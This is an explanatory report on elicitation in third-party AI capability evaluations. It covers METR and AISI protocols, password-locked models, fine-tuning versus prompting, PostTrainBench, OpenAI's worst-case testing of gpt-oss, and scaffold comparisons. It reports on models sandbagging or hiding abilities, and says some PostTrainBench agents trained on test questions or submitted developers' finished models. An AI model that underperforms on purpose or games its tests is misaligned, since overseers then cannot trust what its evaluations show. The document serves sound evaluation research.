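# Elicitation in third-party AI capability evaluations: do outside evaluators match the developers?

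## What elicitation is and why outside scores can fall short

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as fixing a faulty program or breaking into a practice computer network. The score depends on both the model and how the tester runs it. A model may fail a task when given only the question, then solve it when given a command line, clearer instructions and a second try. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompting, tools, supporting software, computing power or further training.

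Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their own models. Outside bodies, known as third-party evaluators, also test them. They include the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Governments and the public rely on these outsiders to check what a model can do. But an outsider who gets less out of a model than its developer does may report that a dangerous ability is absent. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that keeps it from performing as well as it could. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation.

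### How an evaluation runs

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To work through a long task, it needs a scaffold (often called a "harness"), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The scaffold first sends the model the task. The model then writes a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. A program, a second model or a person then marks the result. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

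METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates the work involved. METR's staff first get access to a new model and look at how it behaves. They then try it on a small development set, which is used to tune the setup and kept separate from the test tasks that give the score. Here they choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. Next, they run the model six times independently on each task in the larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on text and time. Finally, they look for reward hacking (getting credit on a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) and check whether the model had enough budget to finish. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR turns the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it predicts that a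 model will succeed half the time.

While tuning, a tester can change the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, including its settings. The prompt takes the least effort to change. The tester can rewrite the instructions, clear up an ambiguity or tell the model to plan before it acts. Tools are things the model can use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. The scaffold controls how the model uses those tools over a long run. It may offer retained reasoning, which lets the model keep its private reasoning from one step to the next. It may also offer compaction, which summarises a long run so that the model keeps what matters when its context (the text it can take in at once) fills up.

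The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens, and is a measure of the compute spent on the task. Fine-tuning is the deepest method because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. Unless the weights are public, outsiders need the developer's permission to fine-tune a model or to use a refusal-free version, which lacks the training or filters that make the model decline requests. Developers usually train models to refuse during post-training, which is all the training after the model has learned to predict text.

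### METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol

In an example protocol for evaluating dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) proposed a way to check whether an evaluator has tuned a model enough. If another team could quickly and predictably raise the model's score on the test tasks, the evaluator has more work to do. For an outside evaluator, the obvious team to consider is the developer's own.

METR's elicitation guidelines, published with the protocol, turn this check into a procedure. The evaluator starts with some basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting independently, and uses the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses whichever performs best. METR supplied some baseline agents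 for this purpose but wrote that it expected developers to have significantly better ones.

Next the evaluator reads through the failures on the development set and sorts them:

- Spurious failures have nothing to do with underlying ability, and one small fix works on nearly any task. A bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it hands in an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left.
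- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry would spoil the tasks where care pays.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model gets a tricky technical concept wrong, or cannot make use of something it read earlier.

The evaluator has to fix every spurious failure and make a good-faith attempt to fix the real ones through training or a better scaffold. The evaluator can either patch tradeoffs wherever they appear or try a general fix on the development set and accept any that remain. Tuning ends when the evaluator has dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five biggest if new kinds keep appearing.

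The evaluator uses the test set only after this. If a run there fails for a spurious reason, the evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, fixes it and continues from that point, or counts the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can count a refusal as a success because METR wants to estimate what someone could get out of the model with moderate further effort, and a little fine-tuning is likely to remove refusals.

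A development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has tuned too closely to the development tasks. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation. If dropping or repeating runs because of spurious failures lowers the total by much, someone may be gaming the evaluation. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team later tries to find one.

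METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published them. Sorting the failures also depends on judgement. An evaluator who has never seen a better scaffold in use may well classify a failure as real when the developer fixed it months ago.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, focuses more on experimental discipline. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They keep test data out of the tuning and allow for differences between the tuning and test tasks. They report results in a consistent format, including the techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques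 that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this as norms that will change. From its reading of the research, AISI concludes that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators, the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES) suggests using two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the data for tuning, and 20–30% only for the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, but evaluators need to keep the sets apart because tuning on the test items can produce a score that the model would not reach on fresh ones.

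### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model breaks into the practice network, it can break into that network, barring reward hacking or a leaked answer. If it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with this prompt, these tools and this budget, and another setup might have worked. A score therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. AISI points out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get more tasks solved.

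The token budget can limit a model's score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on the model's capability, and a run may have failed only because the tester stopped it too early.

Repeating a test many times can still provide little evidence that a model's risk is acceptable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how far a clean result can shift the odds between an acceptable risk and an elevated one. If a model causes harm in 1% of attempts when the risk is elevated and 0.5% when it is acceptable, a hundred attempts without harm shift the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of (0.995/0.99)^100, or about 1.65. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is only 1.05. The calculation also assumes that the testers tried as hard as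 a real attacker would. If they did not, they measured the wrong rate, and more attempts of the same kind will not correct it.

A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model of testing to argue that behaviour alone gives no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can act exactly like one without the ability. On this account, stronger elicitation does not remove the problem, but a more discerning evaluator can.

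The developer's score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer measures only what its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget bring out, so a third party with a better scaffold or more compute can score higher. But several things tend to lower outside scores. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute listed what it needed from developers: a way to switch safeguards off, access to fine-tuning, regular talks with the staff who know the model best, the developer's internal results for calibration, and enough time. An evaluator who lacks any one of these may score lower for reasons unrelated to the model.

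Outside evaluators can also test a degraded version of a model without knowing it. Companies that host a model sometimes run it at reduced numerical precision or with a shorter context, and a misconfigured template can garble its input. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This check works only if the developer has published a score on the same test.

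### Three standards for an outside score

The simplest way to judge whether an outside score falls short is to compare it with the developer's best result. This requires paired scores for the same model on the same kind of task, one from the developer's setup and one from an outside evaluator's. Even if the outside evaluator matches the developer, both scores may be well below what the model can do.

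Safety rules mostly point to a different standard, which is what a capable user or attacker could achieve. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers who sign the code to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both potential misusers and the expected use of the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies on a similar criterion. One policy got 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of relevant attackers. The raters wanted more detail on those resources and on how much compute would go into fine-tuning.

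This standard is a range. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to compute. An amateur with a chatbot subscription and a state agency with stolen weights imply very different standards, and the developer's best result may lie anywhere between them.

The remaining standard is equal conditions, where every model gets the same tasks, prompts, tools and budget, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates these controlled comparisons from tests of a model's strongest performance, and NAAIMES makes much the same distinction. NAAIMES wants all models to be scored identically in every case. Whether the prompts should be identical depends on the purpose, since a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do.

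Measuring a model's average performance can also conflict with finding its upper limit. A benchmark average needs hundreds of tasks, too many for anyone to watch over them all. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small samples when the aim is to find the upper limit, because a person can then step in when a refusal or a broken server stops the agent for reasons unrelated to the skill under test. An evaluator can run an equal-conditions test perfectly and still get a score far below the developer's. The only error would be to read that score as the most the model can do.

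### When elicitation can bound risk

Safety decisions require an upper limit on what a model can do, but tests establish only a lower limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true to infer the upper limit from test results. It divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates to an upper limit on the risk.

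To cover human misuse, the elicitation step uses a red team (people who play the attacker) in place of real attackers. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable, in labour and skill, as the people it replaces. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but they do not outmatch the whole open-source community, which can go on finding better scaffolds and training methods for years after a developer releases a model's weights. Redwood therefore limits the argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer that keeps the weights secure can approximate this condition by repeating the test as methods improve.

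The evaluation also needs a stand-in for the model, because the model might perform worse in the test than in use. Redwood considers two options. A developer can prompt a version that doesn't refuse requests, on the theory that general training to be helpful removes any reluctance that shows up across many tasks. This may miss a model that underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most. The developer can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself. This bounds the model's capability only if a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it for doing so, and the training then removes the behaviour.

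The main limit is that people have to demonstrate or recognise a better performance before training can reward it. If a model's best strategy is one that no human would think of, fine-tuning may only teach it to copy a weaker human strategy. Researchers can test their methods on a password-locked model, which they have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. But this shows only that a method recovers abilities they already knew about. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

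In 2025, Redwood also thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a refusal-free version would be enough. Evaluators have to reassess this for each stronger model. An outside evaluator with neither a refusal-free version nor fine-tuning access cannot use either of Redwood's methods, however skilled its staff.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's setup solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, and an outside evaluator's setup solves 48. The two sides compare their evaluations and attribute 10 tasks of the 22-task difference to tools the outsider lacked, 6 to the outsider's smaller token budget, and 6 to the developer testing a later version of the model.

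Suppose that stricter safeguards apply from a score of 60. The outsider reports that the model is below the line. The usual statistics give no warning, since the 95% confidence interval around 48 out of 100 runs from about 38 to 58. But that interval reflects luck in the draw of tasks and has nothing to do with missing tools. With the developer's tools and budget, the very version that the outsider tested would have scored 64. So the verdict was wrong for that version, even leaving the later one aside. (The elicitation gap here is 16 tasks, not 22, because the last 6 belong to a different model.)

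To deal with this problem, METR's protocol has the evaluator adjust a score for the gains that further elicitation might bring before comparing it with a threshold. Here an allowance of 12 tasks or more would have led to the right decision, but the outside evaluator would have had to choose it without knowing the developer's result of 70.

The split is also shakier than it looks. The figures above come from adding the tools first, then the larger budget, then the later version. But the causes interact. Extra budget does little for a model that has no debugger to spend it on, and a later version may owe most of its advantage to handling tools better. Closing the differences in another order can give quite another account:

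| Order of changes | Due to tools | Due to budget | Due to later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools, budget, version | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Budget, tools, version | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Version, tools, budget | 12 | 9 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 22 tasks, but the budget's share ranges from 2 to 9. An analyst could average the shares over all possible orders, but would need scores for all eight combinations of the three causes, including some that perhaps only the developer can run.

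## Experiments on how much ability fine-tuning brings out

An evaluator who sees a model solve 48 tasks out of 100 usually can't tell whether it could have solved 64. Elicitation methods are hard to compare for the same reason, because nobody knows the best score that an ordinary model can reach. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to hide a known skill behind a password. They then try to recover the skill without the password, and the model's score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

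### How to lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, worked with open models of about 7 billion weights. For each problem they took a strong answer and a weak one. On most tasks the strong answer came from a version of the same model that they had first trained to do the task well, and the weak answer came from a much smaller model, Pythia-1B. They then trained the model on two kinds of pairs:

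- the problem alone, with the weak answer
- the password, the problem and the password again, with the strong answer

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak cases, the prompt instead contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model learned to respond to one particular sentence rather than to any odd remark.

Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it. If a method raises the no-password score to 50%, it has recovered (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 80%, of the hidden performance.

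### What fine-tuning recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples (demonstrations). The demonstrations came from GPT-4 for code and maths, and from the datasets' reference answers for the other two tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Demonstrations that recovered most of the skill | Best result compared with the password score |
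| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Often one | Close |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Often one | Close |
| Explaining a fault in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | A few, for a partial recovery | Well below |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | A few hundred | Close |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. The demonstrations probably caused the shortfall on explaining faults. The model had learned its hidden skill there through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and its explanations were better than the reference ones. When the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations,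 the scores came very close to the password score on every task.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models fine-tuned on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

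Training on demonstrations from one branch of maths, or one level of difficulty, unlocked the rest of maths. When the researchers locked one model on both code and maths, training on examples of either also restored much of the other, sometimes even when each had its own password. On the exam questions, the transfer varied by subject.

An evaluator may have no good demonstrations but still be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For this case, the researchers tried several forms of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and explaining faults. It did worse on maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely finds a correct solution, so there is little to reward. Briefly training the model on mediocre demonstrations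 first often helped.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

These locked models are a poor test of prompting because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make them resist clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared the methods directly and built a tougher lock using circuit breaking. An ordinary password lock trains only what the model writes, while circuit breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is absent.

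The researchers tried prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and on programming problems. The prompting methods included putting solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and writing the first words of the model's answer for it (prefilling). Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it.

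On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the actual ability of both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden skill. Combining techniques tended to improve results. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

An evaluator limited to prompts could have measured these models correctly on a quiz but wrongly reported that one of them couldn't program. That mistake could matter for safety, since tests such as breaking into a practice network look more like programming than a quiz. One plausible reason prompting worked on the quiz but not on programming is that a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program requires the model to sustain the hidden skill over hundreds of tokens.

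Researchers still use both kinds of lock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's internal activity with and without prefilling to find the parts that suppress the skill. It uses prefilling instead of the password because an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation, and because prefilling recovers part of the skill without training or demonstrations. The method still requires access to the model's internals.

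### What locked models can show about ordinary ones

When a method fails on a locked model, it has missed a skill the model certainly has. Success is weaker evidence about the method, because the skill may be unusually easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained most of their models to be good at the task, which probably made the strong behaviour easier to bring out than an untapped ability in an ordinary model. They expect that fine-tuning may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent, and they consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding.

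Some direct evidence suggests that the locks were shallow. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score, even though those answers did not demonstrate the better behaviour. The researchers also trained models with only 18 million weights on a toy task, applying a chain of simple functions to four digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning, but the number of examples was still small.

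Reinforcement learning may look better in these experiments than it would elsewhere. The weak answers came from a model that had learned to imitate the strong one, so a few of them were right and the training could reinforce those. An ordinary model may never produce the behaviour an evaluator wants to reward. Training can also fail to reveal an ability if the model withholds effort during training.

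The design also covers only skills that some prompt could bring out. It can't measure what a model would gain from better tools, a better scaffold or a long training run that teaches it something new. To measure those gains, researchers have to use ordinary models and do without a known right answer.

### METR's comparison with OpenAI's post-training

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had already found that some improvements made after the main training run can help as much as a large increase in training compute, at under 1% of the cost. Who can make such improvements matters for outside evaluation. METR (2024) compared the gains from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with those METR's own staff could add afterwards.

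METR used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and questions that required web searches. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off. METR first ran the GPT-4 base model, which had no post-training, in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. It then ran two released versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. Finally, it kept the later version, from June 2023, and improved the scaffold in stages. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a second model picked the best.

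| Change | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's post-training, same simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% | 30 ± 6% |
| METR's scaffold work, same model | 30 ± 6% | 38 ± 6% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals that METR calculated by resampling the tasks. METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training raised the score by 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25), about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did with METR's best scaffold. METR's own work raised the score by 8 points, which was not statistically significant, despite what METR calls nontrivial effort.

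An outsider who can't train a model depends on the developer for the larger of these gains. If the developer hands over its finished version, the model already includes those 26 points, and any weakness in the outsider's scaffold may lower the score by much less. The risk of underestimating the model's ability is greater with an early version, or with a skill that the developer's post-training hardly touched. The outsider may then start much nearer to 5% than to 30%, and METR's results don't suggest that scaffold work alone would make up the difference.

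The comparison may exaggerate the developer's advantage. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and thinks more effort would have raised that 5%. It also chose tasks at difficulty levels where it expected the agents to differ, which can widen the gaps between them.

Other limits, by contrast, suggest that fine-tuning could bring out more ability than it did here, and METR itself expected substantial room for improvement. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it fine-tuned the model that picked between actions, not the one that proposed them. It hadn't trained GPT-4 on human demonstrations of agent work, an obvious next step. The tasks also weren't particularly dangerous. OpenAI had presumably put less work into dangerous skills, so more easy gains may remain there.

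These results are for GPT-4 and the scaffolds of 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. How much the developer's training adds and how much an outsider adds is still an open question.

### A newer test with full access to the weights

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test whether AI agents can automate AI research, but it also shows how far a modest training effort by an outsider with access to the weights gets compared with the developer's own. Each agent received a small base model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one benchmark to improve on, web access and ten hours on a single data-centre chip. It had to find its own data and choose its own training method. The researchers repeated this for four base models and seven benchmarks, and compared the results with the developers' released post-trained versions.

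The table shows the averages across the four base models, in percent. The agent is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of those tested.

| | All seven benchmarks | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths | Python coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no examples in the prompt* | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| Base model, few-shot prompting | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 5.1 | 31.5 |
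| Base model after the agent's training | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Developer's released version | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 | 71.5 |

*School maths is an exception: its standard test includes ten solved examples.

On average, the agent's training beat few-shot prompting by about 5 points and fell 28 points short of the developers. All of that lead came from function calling, in which the model has to write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the prompted ones by the paper's weighting. The comparison slightly disadvantages the trained models, since they mostly had to answer without examples in the prompt. Still, ten hours of training greatly improved function calling, which is largely a matter of format, but produced no visible improvement in competition maths.

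The agents also beat some of the developers' own versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's release scored 67%. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for the official version, which its developer had specifically trained to use tools. The agents were training for a single benchmark, whereas the developers were building models for general use. A dangerous-capability evaluation is also a narrow target, so an outsider with the weights and a suitable training set might well bring out more of the tested ability than the developer's general release shows.

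The gap has been narrowing as the agents improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%, while the developers' finished models are still at 51.1%. An evaluator who hands the training to an agent also has to watch for reward hacking. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded the developer's finished model and submitted it. Rank and colleagues used a second model to catch these submissions and gave them the base model's score.

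These percentages are not a reliable guide to the largest models. The base models are tiny by current standards, and a team of human specialists with more than ten hours and more than one chip would presumably do better.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI publicly released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone can fine-tune public weights, so testing only the released version would reveal little about what a determined attacker could do. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated such an attacker before the release. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then trained versions of it to score as high as possible on tests of biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing who could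 not build such a model from scratch.

The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model with private weights. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when stricter safeguards apply. Overall, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss were less capable than o3. In biology they were generally the most capable of the open models compared, but usually by a small margin.

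Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. An outside evaluator using only plain prompts on the released model would have recorded a score of zero.

In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, and the improvement on the hardest set of challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, repeated attempts and a scaffold that chose between several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. Most of the remaining failures were general, such as using time poorly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and the model had already received extensive training for agent work.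 As in METR's result with GPT-4, extra effort added little to a model that its developer had already trained well for the purpose.

The study may still understate what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple scaffolds among its weaknesses. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated the worst case for those models and may have overstated how much gpt-oss improves on them.

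### What the outside reviewers did

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the outside reviewers of the method were METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

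METR (2025) published its own account. METR made 17 of the recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight. The adopted recommendations include all four of METR's urgent requests on elicitation, among them one for training data closer to a test on which the model lagged and one for figures that separate refusals from lack of ability. METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them.

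OpenAI accepted only those recommendations from the reviewers that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. It removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

SecureBio went further and tested the fine-tuned model itself. On its automated tests, the model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from China, with web browsing. In its wider assessment, which included hands-on testing, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and lacked its depth.

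### What each kind of access allows

With the full weights, an evaluator can use every method described so far, including supervised training, reinforcement learning and activation steering. The main limits are computing power, skill and data. Ten hours on one chip is a useful amount of training for a model with 4 billion weights, but not for one of the largest models.

A fine-tuning interface lets the evaluator submit training examples while the developer keeps the weights. The one that METR used in 2024 offered only supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted just a small part of the model. Even with these limits, an evaluator that can grade answers can collect the model's best attempts, send them back as training examples and repeat. This method recovered most of the hidden coding skill in the password experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues note that more complex behaviour may require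 reinforcement-learning expertise like the developers'.

The evaluator can also ask the developer to do the training, as happened with gpt-oss. This lets the evaluator benefit from the developer's best methods and staff. But the developer then decides which requests to carry out, and the evaluator must trust much of the work unless it can also test the resulting model, as SecureBio did. The evaluator's agreement with the developer largely determines which of these options are available.

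An evaluator with only query access can put solved examples in the prompt, prefill answers if the interface allows it, build a better scaffold, or combine several of these techniques. It can also sample many attempts, though this takes a lot of compute when each one rarely succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest hacking challenges to solve 75% of them.

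Few-shot prompting is a good place to start because it takes little effort and matched or beat ten hours of training on several PostTrainBench tasks. It is least reliable when the answers are long and the model's training suppresses the skill, as in the programming half of *The Elicitation Game*. Even query access lets an evaluator count refusals separately from failed attempts, as METR asked OpenAI to do. Otherwise, a model that declined every question would score zero and could be mistaken for one that didn't know the answers.

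## Experiments that change only the scaffold and tools

An evaluator who can only send queries to a model can still choose the scaffold. Developers now release their own scaffolds, notably OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and can train their models to work well in them. An outside evaluator using a general-purpose scaffold might therefore elicit less capability from the same model. Researchers can measure this effect by running one model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. In four such comparisons from late 2025 and 2026, the results ranged from no detectable difference to nearly double the score.

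### How ReAct, Triframe, Codex and Claude Code work

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails its tests.

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is the simplest of these scaffolds and adds almost nothing to the basic loop of commands and outputs. The model writes out its reasoning, takes one action, such as running the tests, and sees the result before choosing the next.

METR's Triframe makes several calls to the model before every action:

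1. An advisor suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose a next action, such as reading the error log or editing a file.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold carries out the proposal with the highest rating, and the cycle starts again.

METR built the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. Its advisor, actors and raters are all the same model with different instructions.

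Codex has a loop much like ReAct's but gives the model more to start with. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex first assembles a prompt from instructions written for the particular model, a list of tools, the rules on file access, the current folder and the user's request. The tools include a command line and a plan that the model can update. If the model replies with a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the output and the model's encrypted reasoning to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead, even if it is only asking a question. Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a set length.

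Claude Code also has a simple main loop. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model gathers context, acts and checks the results, and decides what each step requires. To fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It can also hand work to subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own context. A subagent might search a large codebase and return only a summary, which saves room in the main context. As the main context fills up, Claude Code compacts the conversation and may lose detailed instructions from early on.

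Developers designed Claude Code and Codex mainly for interactive use. A Claude Code user can interrupt the model and redirect it, and Codex returns control to the user after each message. In an automated evaluation nobody replies, so a model may end its attempt by stopping to ask a question.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR usually measures time horizons with the ReAct or Triframe scaffold. Some readers doubted that these could compete with products that developers had put so much work into. In February 2026, METR checked this by running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, using the larger set of tasks from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary measurements suggested that each model was in the better of METR's two scaffolds.

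METR compared the results by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be chosen. For a test with 100 tasks, the analyst draws 100 at random from the original set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some tasks appear more than once and about 37 don't appear at all. The analyst then calculates both scaffolds' time horizons on this sample, notes which is longer, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

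Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so METR's scaffold was ahead in roughly 85%. Neither difference is statistically significant, because by the usual standard one scaffold would have to win about 97.5% of the samples. The percentages also don't measure the size of any difference. Two equally good scaffolds would be expected to split the samples evenly, but a noisy test can also miss a moderate gap.

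METR made some effort to treat the developers' scaffolds fairly. It added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left, and retried requests that timed out. It looked for tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's own scaffold, and checked the transcripts for technical faults. The scoring code had sometimes rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also scanned all the runs for cheating.

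Claude Code and Codex might also have needed a larger token budget. METR had given each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. To check whether this was enough, METR plotted the score at each level of token use, counting any unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

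Behaviour in some of the transcripts may explain why the developers' scaffolds had no clear advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of the queries in an automatic script and failed to print the results.

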